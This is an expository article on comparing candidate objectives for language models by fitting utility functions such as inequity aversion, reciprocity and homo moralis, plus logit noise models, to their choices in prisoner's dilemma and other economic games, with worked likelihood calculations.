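# Comparing candidate objectives for a language model by fitting them to its choices in games

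## What is being compared, and what a likelihood measures

Researchers now study large language models much as experimental economists study people, by putting a model in a simple game with stated payoffs and recording what it chooses. They can use these records to work out what the model's choices aim at. They write down several possible objectives, such as earning as much as possible or keeping payoffs equal, turn each into a formula that predicts choices, and check which formula best predicts the recorded choices. Economists and psychologists developed this method for human subjects.

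The prisoner's dilemma shows why the work needs formulas. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R; if both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S, with T > R > P > S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses only the order of these payoffs, but their sizes matter when someone fits formulas to choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) uses T = 90, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 10 in one of its games. Defecting earns 90 instead of 75 against a cooperator and 30 instead of 10 against a defector, so it earns more whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, each gets 30, whereas each would get 75 if both cooperated.

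Suppose a language model cooperates in this game. It may care about total payoff, since cooperating with a cooperator yields 150 points between the two players and defecting yields 100. It may dislike unequal payoffs (cooperating gives each player 75, while defecting gives 90 to the defector and 10 to the cooperator), or it may follow a rule against defecting on someone who cooperates. Even a selfish player may cooperate if there is another round. Against a partner who opens with cooperation and then copies the player's last move, defecting twice earns 90 + 30 = 120, while cooperating first and defecting second earns 75 + 90 = 165. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) adds the possibility that the model has misjudged how its opponent will play.

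### Why a cooperation rate cannot name an objective

Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the sequential form of the game, in which the second mover sees the first mover's choice before choosing. Over six sets of payoffs, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first mover, 98% as second mover after the first mover cooperated, and 2% after the first mover defected. The corresponding rates for human subjects were 30%, 31% and 6%.

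The 97% figure alone is consistent with nearly any objective. Lu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to estimate how likely the other player was to cooperate. In the 90/75/30/10 game, its estimates were 69% if GPT-4o cooperated first and 31% if it defected first. With those expectations, cooperating first earns 0.69 × 75 + 0.31 × 10, or about 55 points, and defecting first earns 0.31 × 90 + 0.69 × 30, or about 49, so even a purely selfish first mover would cooperate.

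The second mover's choices are more informative, because the second mover already knows what the first mover did. In this game GPT-4o always cooperated after cooperation and never after defection. Selfishness explains the defections but not the cooperation, which gives up 15 points. Concern for total payoff explains the cooperation, but it would also have led GPT-4o to cooperate with defectors, since that raises the total from 60 to 100. Dislike of inequality explains both responses, and it also explains the first move if the dislike of being behind is not much stronger than the dislike of being ahead. But selfishness combined with a rule against defecting on cooperators explains the choices just as well, and so does reciprocity, a concern for the other player that depends on how that player has behaved.

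A cooperation rate is also hard to interpret without the payoffs. In another of the games, R was only 45, with T still 90 and S still 10. The total is then higher when the second mover defects on a cooperator (100 points) than when both cooperate (90), so a player who cares about the total should defect, but GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time. Cooperation rates also differ between models. Given the same tasks, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly cooperated except by accepting offers in a bargaining game, which is what a selfish player would do.

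That bargaining game is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. Rejection leaves both with nothing or almost nothing. Three other games recur in this work. In a dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no say, so expectations about the other's response don't affect the choice. In a trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money, which then grows, and the trustee decides whether to return part of it or keep it all. In a public goods game, each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pot. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the players in total.

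### From objective to likelihood

A utility function is a formula that assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for those the player prefers more. For a selfish player, the number is just the player's own points. For a player with some concern for the other, it might be the player's own points plus *w* times the other's points, where *w* is a free parameter that the investigator estimates from the choices. A player with *w* = 0 is selfish, and one with *w* = 1 cares about the total payoff. In the 90/75/30/10 game, a second mover who has seen the first mover cooperate compares 75 + 75*w* for cooperating with 90 + 10*w* for defecting, and prefers to cooperate once *w* exceeds about 0.23.

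Such a formula ranks the options but does not specify how often a player picks a lower-ranked one, and a language model may give different answers to the same question. The investigator therefore adds a noise model, which turns utilities into probabilities. Together, the formula and the noise model form a candidate objective that assigns a probability to every possible choice.

A candidate's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed choices. For a series of choices, it is the product of the separate probabilities. In an example from Abels and colleagues, a player contributes four units to a public good. If a candidate gave this action a probability of 0.3, its likelihood is multiplied by 0.3. The calculation below uses invented probabilities for three choices in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, with a coin toss for comparison.

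| Observed choice | Total payoff | Dislike of inequality | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Defects after defection | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood (product) | 0.081 | 0.504 | 0.125 |
| Log-likelihood (sum of natural logs) | −2.51 | −0.69 | −2.08 |

The total-payoff candidate does best on the first two choices but still ends up below the coin toss, because it gave the third a probability of only one in ten. A single confident mistake can greatly lower a likelihood. The inequality candidate makes the three choices about six times as probable as the total-payoff candidate does. Its 50.4% is the probability of the choices given the candidate, not the probability that the candidate is right given the choices. The likelihoods of rival candidates need not add up to one, and all the candidates could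 fit poorly.

The last row is there because products of many probabilities become extremely small. Lu and colleagues' design yields up to 2,100 two-way choices, and choosing by coin toss would give any particular record of that length a probability of about 10⁻⁶³², which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide for psychologists, therefore recommend adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The log-likelihood puts candidates in the same order as the likelihood, and a value closer to zero means a better fit. The probability of each choice must take account of what the player had seen by that point, which matters in repeated games. In Lu and colleagues' study, each scenario was a fresh conversation, so GPT-4o saw no earlier play.

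### From human subjects to language models

Economists turned to these formulas because people in laboratory games often do not maximise their own payoff. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs, in 1999. In 2002, Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a concern for joint welfare that could also depend on the other player's conduct. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull later proposed *homo moralis*, a player who gives some weight to the payoff that would result if the other player acted the same way. Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners’ dilemma*, compared six utility functions on the choices of 96 students in Zürich. Selfishness was compatible with about 28% of the observations, inequity aversion with about 60%, and three other utility functions with 82% or 83% each. Compatibility is a lenient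 test because, as Miettinen and colleagues point out, a player indifferent between all outcomes is compatible with every choice, so assuming such a player predicts nothing. A likelihood avoids this problem because a candidate's probabilities for the available options must sum to one, so an indifferent player, who gives each option equal probability, scores no better than random guessing. Miettinen and colleagues also compared likelihoods, with broadly similar results. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, then estimated the strength of several motives at once and found considerable differences between people.

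Language models were first used in this literature as stand-ins for human subjects. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a set of dictator games from Charness and Rabin. With no instruction about what to care about, the most capable version picked the option with the larger total payoff. When told to care only about fairness, the total payoff or its own payoff, it mostly chose accordingly. However, even when told to care only about fairness, it did not give up 1,000 points for equality in a game where the equal option left both players with nothing. The weaker versions almost always took the option labelled "Left", which happened to be the selfish one, and Horton could not tell whether selfishness or the order of the options was responsible. Horton meant the experiments as a cheap way to learn about people, and inferred the objectives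 directly from the choices, without a noise model or a likelihood. In a later version under the same title, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) call the GPT-3 results badly out of date. With no instruction, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model tended to favour the total payoff, while Llama 3 70B tended to favour its own.

In 2025 and 2026 several groups began to fit utility functions to language models' choices. Lu and colleagues adopted the games and estimation method of van Leeuwen and Alger. As Abels and colleagues recount, Cook and colleagues estimated inequity aversion from dictator-style allocations, and Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated attitudes to risk from the probabilities that models attach to their answers. Abels and colleagues fitted preferences and decision errors together in three games with conflicting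 motives. Other researchers test whether a model's choices are consistent enough to fit any utility function. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the answer depends on the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of decision. This is a reason to be careful about saying that a language model has a single utility function.

### The order of the work

Wilson and Collins set out an order of work that transfers to language models with little change:

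1. Write each objective as a utility function and join it to a noise model. The rivals to the favoured candidate should have a real chance of winning.
2. Choose games and payoffs, then simulate choices from every candidate. If the simulated choices look alike, change the games.
3. Collect the language model's choices.
4. Fit each candidate by finding the parameter values that give the observed choices the highest likelihood.
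5. Run a recovery test: simulate choices from a known candidate and check that the analysis finds that candidate and its parameters.
6. Score the candidates, allowing for the fact that extra free parameters improve the fit whether or not they mean anything.
7. Check that the winner describes the choices well in its own right, and try it on games that played no part in the fitting.

Wilson and Collins put simulation before data collection because no later analysis can recover a distinction that the games never tested.

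### Choosing "as if"

A fitted utility function describes the model as choosing *as if* it were maximising that function, with some noise. For GPT-4o, Lu and colleagues' fit deducts 0.61 points of utility for each point the model is ahead of the other player, and only 0.04 for each point it is behind; the human figures were 0.24 and 0.16. Defecting on a cooperator in the 90/75/30/10 game is then worth 90 − 0.61 × 80, or about 41, well below the 75 from cooperating. (This calculation leaves out the fit's small *homo moralis* term.) The formula reproduces the choice whether or not GPT-4o computes payoff gaps. Lu and colleagues describe the estimates as a summary of behaviour and suggest that the model may be applying a fixed rule, to cooperate when possible, since its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. Abels and colleagues similarly caution that their noise model may describe imperfect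 reasoning that never calculates the values in question.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Horton, who wanted useful simulations of people, could appeal to Milton Friedman's argument that economists should judge a theory by its results rather than the realism of its assumptions. Someone who wants to know what objective a model learned in training needs more than a good fit, because two mechanisms can agree in every game tested and disagree in the next one. For example, when T = 100, R = 50, P = 45 and S = 40, the fitted aversion to being ahead now favours defecting against a cooperator, since defection is worth 100 − 0.61 × 60, or about 63, and cooperation is worth 50. A model following the fixed rule would still cooperate.

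## Writing each candidate objective as a utility function

In a two-player game, most candidate objectives depend only on the player's own payoff (*own*) and the other player's payoff (*other*), and they differ in how they combine the two. The differences are easy to calculate in a sequential prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If the first mover cooperates, the second mover can cooperate, so that each player gets 3 points, or defect, to get 4 points and leave the other player with 0. If the first mover defects, the second mover can cooperate, to get 0 points and give the other player 4, or defect, so that each player gets 1. In both cases, cooperating instead of defecting lowers the second mover's payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 3.

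### Own payoff, total payoff and altruism

The selfish candidate is U = *own*. It has no free parameters, and several other candidates reduce to it when their parameters are zero.

The total-payoff candidate is U = *own* + *other*, again with no free parameters. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used this sum as a "utilitarian" reward in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, where they trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these same payoffs. The sum is only loosely utilitarian, because utilitarians care about welfare, and adding up points assumes that a point is worth the same to both players.

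Weighted altruism is U = *own* + *a* × *other*, which is the earlier formula with the weight *w* renamed *a*. A negative *a* describes spite. An altruist values the other player's points at the same rate regardless of who is ahead or how the other player has behaved.

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, an altruist cooperates after cooperation if *a* exceeds (T − R)/(R − S), and after defection if *a* exceeds (P − S)/(T − P). Both thresholds are 1/3 in the 4/3/1/0 game, so an altruist there either always cooperates or never does. With the payoffs Miettinen and colleagues used (T = 50, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 5), the thresholds are 4/5 and 1/8. An altruist with *a* = 1/2 would defect after cooperation and cooperate after defection, where giving up 5 points gives the other player 40. No value of *a* makes an altruist cooperate only after cooperation in that game, so altruism cannot account for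 the 36 of their 96 students who did.

The altruism formula also makes sharing all-or-nothing. A dictator dividing ten points keeps all ten if *a* is below 1, because each point given away lowers the dictator's utility by 1 and raises it by only *a*. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), a review of utility functions for games, reports that real gifts cluster at zero and at half. Altruism with *a* below 1 can produce only the cluster at zero.

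### Inequity aversion and social welfare

Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion subtracts something from the player's own payoff whenever the two payoffs differ:

U = *own* − α × max(*other* − *own*, 0) − β × max(*own* − *other*, 0)

Only one of the two deductions can apply at a time. The weight α measures envy, the dislike of being behind, and β measures guilt, the dislike of being ahead. With more than two players, the formula averages the gaps over all the other players, so it can be used in public goods games. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0 and below 1. They also assumed that β is no larger than α, which means that people mind being ahead no more than being behind. Capraro and colleagues explain that the limit of 1 excludes people who would give away all their money just to stop being ahead.

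This formula fits choices in the dictator game better than altruism does. Giving away one point narrows the gap by two, so a dictator with β above 1/2 splits the money equally and one with β below 1/2 keeps everything, which matches the two clusters. It also explains why the same person might be generous in one game and destructive in another. Fehr and Charness (2024) point out in their review, *Social Preferences*, that such a player values the other's payoff positively when ahead and negatively when behind. For example, a responder who rejects a low offer in an ultimatum game gives up a little money to take away a lot of the proposer's.

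Charness and Rabin objected in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* that the games behind this theory could not isolate a dislike of inequality, because people could reduce inequality by hurting someone only when they also had a reason to retaliate. They ran 29 games designed to separate such motives. In one choice that Fehr and Charness recount, half the subjects chose 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each. Inequity aversion cannot produce this choice, because its utility, 375 − 375α, is below the equal split's 400 for any α of zero or more.

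Charness and Rabin's alternative is a weighted average of the two payoffs:

U = (1 − weight) × *own* + weight × *other*

The weight on the other person's payoff is ρ (rho) when the player is ahead and σ (sigma) when the player is behind. Charness and Rabin's social-welfare candidate requires 1 ≥ ρ ≥ σ ≥ 0. Such a player wants both people to have more, and cares more about each person's payoff when that person has less. A player with σ above about 0.07 would choose 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each. For larger groups, Charness and Rabin combine the player's own payoff with the group's total and the payoff of its worst-off member.

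Studies of human subjects don't clearly favour either theory. Fehr and Charness report that inequity-averse people made up 7% to 12% of several student samples but 23% to 68% of samples from the broader population. They also cite a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, covering 297 estimates from 41 articles, in which the average weight on the other's payoff was 0.33 when ahead and −0.53 when behind. In strategic games alone, the averages were 0.21 and −0.73. In the 4/3/1/0 game, a second mover needs a weight above 0.25 when ahead to cooperate with a cooperator, so the overall average predicts cooperation and the strategic-game average predicts defection. An investigator studying a language model therefore has good reason to test both theories and little reason to borrow parameter values from human studies.

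### Reciprocity

The formulas so far don't depend on how the other player has behaved. Charness and Rabin add a third parameter, θ (theta), and subtract it from both weights when the other player has misbehaved. For example, a player with σ = 0.3 and θ = 0.5 puts a weight of 0.3 on the payoff of a player who is ahead, or −0.2 if that player has misbehaved.

The investigator must then define misbehaviour. Van Leeuwen and Alger, following Charness and Rabin, count a first move as misbehaviour if it rules out the outcome with the largest total payoff, and as nice if it keeps that outcome available. In the 4/3/1/0 game the largest total is 6, which requires the first mover to cooperate, so defection is misbehaviour. In the earlier game with T = 90, R = 45 and S = 10, the largest total is 100, which the second mover can still reach after either opening move. Defecting first is not misbehaviour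 in that game, so a player with this utility function would not retaliate against it. A different definition would give a different candidate, so the investigator should fix the definition before looking at the choices.

Van Leeuwen and Alger use separate parameters for returning harm and returning good. They write the utility function as inequity aversion with two adjustments:

U = *own* − (α + *q*δ) × max(*other* − *own*, 0) − (β + *p*γ) × max(*own* − *other*, 0)

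Here *q* is 1 if the other player misbehaved and 0 otherwise, and *p* is 1 if the other player was nice and 0 otherwise. The parameter δ (delta) increases envy towards someone who misbehaved, and γ (gamma) increases guilt towards someone who was nice.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, estimated payoff-based and reciprocal motives together for 174 Swiss students. When ahead, the average student would pay 33 cents to raise the other person's payoff by a dollar, and up to 50 cents if that person had been kind. In the 4/3/1/0 game, a player who cooperates gives up a third of a point for each point the other player gains, so this average student would be about indifferent when ahead, but could clearly prefer to cooperate after a kindness. Overall, though, payoff-based motives were considerably stronger than reciprocity. About 40% of the students were strong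 altruists, who would pay 86 cents when ahead and 19 cents when behind. At those rates, a second mover cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection even without reciprocity, so this pattern alone does not show that a player is reciprocating.

More elaborate theories define kindness through beliefs. In models by Rabin, by Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, and by Falk and Fischbacher, a player judges an action partly by what the other player seems to have intended. Someone who defects because they expect to be exploited has behaved less unkindly than someone who defects on a person they expected to cooperate. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, players resent someone who refuses to share equally more than someone who refuses to take the smaller share. Fitting such a model requires knowing what the player believes and what the player thinks the other believes, which Fehr and Charness note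 makes the preferences hard to identify.

David Levine's version is simpler, since the weight a player puts on the other's payoff varies only with how altruistic the other player seems. The weight is (*a* + *m* × *b*)/(1 + *m*), where *a* is the player's own altruism, *b* is the other player's, and *m* is how much the other's altruism matters. With *a* = 0.2 and *m* = 1, the weight is 0.4 towards someone with *b* = 0.6 and 0.1 towards someone with *b* = 0. Only the first weight exceeds 1/3, so in the 4/3/1/0 game the player would cooperate with the first person but not the second.

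### Three ways to write a rule

A rule such as "do not defect against a cooperator" permits some actions and forbids others, but it does not assign values to outcomes. It also applies only once someone has decided which actions count as cooperating and defecting. Tennant and colleagues' prompts, for instance, label the two actions only "action1" and "action2". There are at least three ways to turn such a rule into a candidate utility function, and each leaves out part of what philosophers mean by deontological ethics, the view that actions can be right or wrong apart from their consequences.

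#### A penalty for breaking the rule

Tennant and colleagues' deontological reward is −ξ (xi), with ξ = 3, if the player defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 for any other legal move. The rule uses the opponent's previous move because both players in their repeated game move at the same time. In a sequential game, the natural counterpart to that previous move is the first mover's choice. The first mover's own reward is then 0 for every legal move, since nobody has yet cooperated or defected.

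If this penalty is the whole utility function, the player ignores payoffs. It won't defect against a cooperator, but it is indifferent between cooperating with a defector and defecting. Tennant and colleagues also used a combined reward, with U = *own* − ξ if the player breaks the rule and U = *own* otherwise. This player obeys the rule and otherwise pursues its own payoff.

In the combined form, the player defects on a cooperator whenever the gain from doing so, T − R, exceeds the penalty ξ. A penalty of 3 prevents this in the 4/3/1/0 game, where the gain is 1, but not in the 90/75/30/10 game, where it is 15. The investigator therefore has to decide whether ξ is a fixed number of points or grows with the stakes. Most deontologists would deny that a gain, at least a modest one, can justify breaking the rule. Many would also object to adding up penalties. A player who minimises the total penalty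 would break the rule today to avoid breaking it twice tomorrow, whereas on a common deontological view the duty is not to break it now.

Economists have developed versions of the penalty that allow for degrees of wrongness. In a model by Krupka and Weber, which Capraro and colleagues describe, utility is the value of the player's own payoff plus a weight times a rating of how socially appropriate the action is. The penalty is the special case with only two ratings, forbidden and not forbidden. Krupka and Weber obtained their ratings by asking people. The ratings measure what people approve of, which may differ from what the player thinks is right. Capraro and colleagues give the example of a vegan who expects others to approve of buying a steak.

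#### A hard constraint

A second approach deletes the forbidden actions and lets the player maximise some other utility function, such as its own payoff, over the remaining actions. This is the limit of the combined penalty as ξ goes to infinity, where no gain is large enough to justify a violation.

A hard constraint is difficult to handle statistically because it gives every forbidden action a probability of zero. The likelihood of the record is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so one violation makes it zero. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o defected on a cooperator in about seven of some 300 choices. Those seven would eliminate a candidate that forbids such defection, however well it predicted the other choices. The investigator can keep the candidate by allowing for occasional lapses, but its likelihood then depends on an assumption about noise as well as on the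 rule.

A hard constraint is also stricter than much deontological ethics, since many deontologists accept that a duty can give way when the stakes are extreme. Duties can conflict, and if every available action breaks some rule, the constraint rules them all out. The utility function doesn't capture motive either. Kant distinguished between acting from duty and merely acting in accordance with it, but a player who obeys the rule out of habit has the same utility function here as one who obeys it on principle.

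#### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis* starts from Kant's idea that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. Its utility function is

U = (1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*)

where π(*x*, *y*) is the player's own expected payoff from using strategy *x* against strategy *y*. The second term is the payoff the player would get if the other player used *x* as well. The weight κ (kappa) runs from 0, which is selfishness, to 1.

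If both players move at once in the 4/3/1/0 game, *homo moralis* gets a utility of 3 from cooperating with a cooperator and 4(1 − κ) + κ = 4 − 3κ from defecting. Against a defector, it gets 3κ from cooperating and 1 from defecting. In both cases it cooperates if κ exceeds 1/3, so it behaves like an altruist.

When one player moves first, the predictions change because a strategy must now specify what to do as first mover, after cooperation and after defection. Each player is equally likely to get either role, so we can ask what would happen if both followed the same strategy. If that strategy starts with cooperation, nobody ever faces an opening defection, so the second term doesn't favor cooperating with a defector. It does favor cooperating with a cooperator, since both players then get 3 in either role, whereas defecting would give them 4 as second mover and 0 as first mover. By the method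 of Miettinen and colleagues, this player cooperates after cooperation if κ exceeds 1/3, and defects after defection for any κ below 1.

A plan that starts with defection reverses the prediction. If both players follow it, the second mover always faces a defection, so the second term favours cooperating with a defector and doesn't affect how to treat a cooperator. Predicting what a *homo moralis* second mover will do therefore requires knowing what that player would do as first mover. The prediction can also depend on the player's beliefs. Miettinen and colleagues evaluate the second mover's choice once the first move is known, but Lu and colleagues evaluate whole plans in advance, which multiplies the payoff lost by cooperating with a cooperator by the probability of meeting one. If the player thinks half of first movers cooperate, the threshold for κ falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

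Van Leeuwen and Alger describe an intermediate κ as a "partly deontological" motivation. The formula captures the idea of testing an action by imagining that everyone acts the same way, but it uses the player's own payoff to value the imagined result, so maximizing it can lead to an action that looks plainly wrong. In the game with T = 90, R = 45 and S = 10, two players who always cooperate get 45 each. If both instead cooperate as first mover and defect as second mover, they average (90 + 10)/2 = 50 over the two roles. A *homo moralis* with κ = 1 who cooperates first would therefore break the rule against defecting on cooperators, because everyone gains on average from taking turns at being exploited.

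Another objection, from Capraro and colleagues, is that if π is a money payoff, *homo moralis* depends only on outcomes, so the wording of a game should not affect its choices. But people cooperate at different rates depending on whether a prisoner's dilemma is called "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". If π is something other than money, Alger and Weibull's theory does not specify what. The objection applies equally to the selfish, altruistic and inequity-averse candidates. A penalty or constraint can depend on wording, but only if the investigator specifies how the words affect which actions count as violations.

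### What each candidate predicts for one second mover

The table gives the utility of cooperating, followed by the utility of defecting, in the 4/3/1/0 game. The *homo moralis* row assumes a player who cooperates as first mover, and its formula is doubled to remove a fraction. The predictions are for a player who makes no mistakes.

| Candidate | After cooperation: cooperate / defect | After defection: cooperate / defect | Predicted choices |
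|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 | Always defects |
| Total payoff | 6 / 4 | 4 / 2 | Always cooperates |
| Altruism | 3 + 3*a* / 4 | 4*a* / 1 + *a* | Always cooperates if *a* > 1/3; otherwise always defects |
| Inequity aversion | 3 / 4 − 4β | −4α / 1 | Cooperates only after cooperation if β > 1/4; otherwise always defects |
| Social welfare | 3 / 4 − 4ρ | 4σ / 1 | Always cooperates if σ > 1/4; only after cooperation if ρ > 1/4 > σ; otherwise always defects |
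| Reciprocity, with α + δ ≥ 0 | 3 / 4 − 4(β + γ) | −4(α + δ) / 1 | Cooperates only after cooperation if β + γ > 1/4; otherwise always defects |
| Penalty alone | 0 / −ξ | 0 / 0 | Cooperates after cooperation; indifferent after defection |
| Own payoff with penalty | 3 / 4 − ξ | 0 / 1 | Cooperates only after cooperation if ξ > 1; otherwise always defects |
| Own payoff with hard constraint | 3 / forbidden | 0 / 1 | Cooperates only after cooperation |
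| *Homo moralis* | 3 + 3κ / 4 | 0 / 1 − κ | Cooperates only after cooperation if κ > 1/3; otherwise always defects |

Six of the ten candidates can produce a player who cooperates only after cooperation, so this game by itself cannot be used to tell them apart. The penalty alone makes the unusual prediction that a player will be indifferent when responding to a defector and will choose each response half the time, which is easy to test. GPT-4o nearly always defected on defectors, which counts against this candidate even though those choices never break the rule.

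Predicting a first mover's choice requires averaging the utilities over the player's beliefs about the reply, as in the earlier calculation for GPT-4o. Suppose a first mover expects the second mover to defect after a defection and to cooperate with probability *p* after cooperation. A selfish first mover then cooperates if 3*p* exceeds 1, that is, if *p* is above 1/3. An inequity-averse one with α = 0.5 also loses utility from getting 0 when the other player gets 4, so it cooperates only if *p* is above 0.6.

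This result helps explain a puzzle in the human data. As Miettinen and colleagues point out, if everyone held correct beliefs, inequity-averse people would cooperate less often as first movers than selfish people. Yet among their students, 92% of those who cooperated as second movers only after cooperation also cooperated as first movers, compared with 29% of those who always defected as second movers. Using each student's stated beliefs in the formula removed much of this conflict. Without those beliefs, an investigator could easily fault a utility function when the mistake was in the assumptions about what the player expected.

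### Special cases and parameter ranges

The candidates that depend only on payoffs are all the same formula with different parameters. The formula is Charness and Rabin's weighted average of the two players' payoffs, which puts one weight on the other player's payoff when the model is ahead and another when it is behind.

| Candidate | Weight on the other's payoff when ahead | Weight when behind |
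|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Total payoff | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Altruism | *a*/(1 + *a*) | *a*/(1 + *a*) |
| Inequity aversion | β, from 0 to just below 1 | −α, with α at least as large as β |
| Social welfare | ρ, from 0 to 1 | σ, from 0 to ρ |
| Competitive | ρ, at most 0 | σ, no higher than ρ |

The last row describes a player who always wants to do better than the other, another possibility Charness and Rabin list. Altruism and total payoff change scale when rewritten this way. Total payoff, for example, becomes the average of the two payoffs instead of their sum. Rescaling keeps the ranking of options but changes the size of the utility differences, which affects how often a noisy player makes mistakes.

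Van Leeuwen and Alger's full utility function also includes the reciprocity terms and *homo moralis*. Setting δ, γ and κ to zero leaves inequity aversion, and setting α and β to zero too leaves selfishness. The combined penalty lies outside this family because it depends on the kind of action the player took as well as on payoffs. It reduces to selfishness at ξ = 0 and approaches the hard constraint as ξ grows. The penalty alone has no payoff term, so at ξ = 0 it describes a player who is indifferent to everything rather than a selfish one.

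Because of this overlap, a name such as "inequity aversion" does not define a candidate until the investigator states its parameter range. Inequity aversion and social welfare have only the selfish player in common within their published ranges, but Miettinen and colleagues observe that they are mathematically identical without those ranges. In their study, inequity aversion was compatible with 60% of students when α had to be at least as large as β, and with 79% when both only had to be non-negative. With no restrictions, inequity aversion and their version of social welfare were each compatible with 95%. A comparison that leaves the parameters unrestricted may therefore be testing the same formula under two names.

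Restrictions can also exclude the player under study. Lu and colleagues placed no limits on the parameters when they fitted GPT-4o's choices. Their estimates put guilt (β = 0.61) far above envy (α = 0.04), which is outside Fehr and Schmidt's range and, because α is positive, just outside the social-welfare range. The human estimates they used for comparison are also outside both ranges. Imposing Fehr and Schmidt's ordering on such data would force the estimate towards the boundary where α equals β. Miettinen and colleagues' fit was on that boundary, with both parameters at 0.40, when they treated all their students as alike. The ordering belongs in the candidate if the aim is to test Fehr and Schmidt's theory, but for describing a language model it is safer to let α and β take any non-negative values and to report when guilt is larger.

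## Modelling noise in the choices

Without a noise model, a utility function, like the hard constraint, gives the whole record a likelihood of zero if it rules out a single choice in it. A language model's answers vary, so in a long record every candidate would probably score zero, and the scores couldn't be used to compare them. Chui, Hartline and Wright faced this problem in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022) when they fitted Nash equilibrium, in which every player responds perfectly to the others, to people's choices. They solved it by allowing a very small amount of noise, so that an unexpected action had a tiny probability instead of zero.

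The noise model also determines how much each kind of mistake counts against a candidate, so it can affect which candidate wins.

### The logit choice rule

The usual noise model is the logit choice rule. One derivation supposes that the player maximises utility plus a random amount that the investigator can't see. The player values option *i* at

*u*ᵢ + εᵢ/λ

where *u*ᵢ is the option's utility and εᵢ is an independent draw from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of a draw below *x* is exp(−e⁻ˣ). The larger the precision λ, the less the random part matters. The player chooses option *i* if every other option *j* has εⱼ below εᵢ + λ(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ). The probability of that follows in three steps:

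1. Suppose εᵢ equals *x*. The probability that option *j* falls short is exp(−e⁻ˣ × exp(−λ(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ))), and the probability that all the others fall short is the product of these terms.
2. Multiply the product by the Gumbel density at *x*, which is e⁻ˣ × exp(−e⁻ˣ). The result is e⁻ˣ × exp(−*S*e⁻ˣ), where *S* is the sum of exp(−λ(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)) over all the options, including *i* itself.
3. Integrate over all values of *x*, which gives 1/*S*. Multiplying the top and bottom by exp(λ*u*ᵢ) gives the logit rule:

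P(*i*) = exp(λ*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ*u*ⱼ)

With two options, the probability of choosing one is 1/(1 + exp(−λ × gap)), where the gap is that option's utility minus the other's. In the 4/3/1/0 game, a second mover who cares about total payoff gets 6 from cooperating with a cooperator and 4 from defecting. With λ = 1, this player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. A selfish second mover gets 3 from cooperating and 4 from defecting, and so cooperates with probability 0.27. With λ = 5, the selfish player's probability falls to 0.007, and with λ = 0 both types of player choose at random.

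Bland and Turocy (2024) point out in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that the precision λ is measured in inverse units of utility. If an investigator records payoffs in cents instead of dollars, λ must be a hundred times smaller to describe the same choices. For the same reason, choices alone can't separate the scale of utility from λ. Bland and Turocy also justify the logit probabilities without relying on the Gumbel distribution. When the expected payoff of each option is fixed, these probabilities are the most random ones that still earn a given total payoff.

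The logit rule implies that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. Language models don't always behave this way. In the portfolio choices studied in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, adding a third asset that was plainly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other. Which of the two it preferred was more stable, so the effect changed choices mainly when the model was nearly indifferent between them.

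Another implication is that players make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, used this to separate noise from altruism. They asked 32 students to divide 25 tokens between themselves and a public good in ten different games. A token was worth 5 cents if kept, but if contributed it returned 2 or 4 cents to the contributor and 2 to 12 cents to each other group member. A selfish player should contribute nothing, so any mistake they make looks like generosity.

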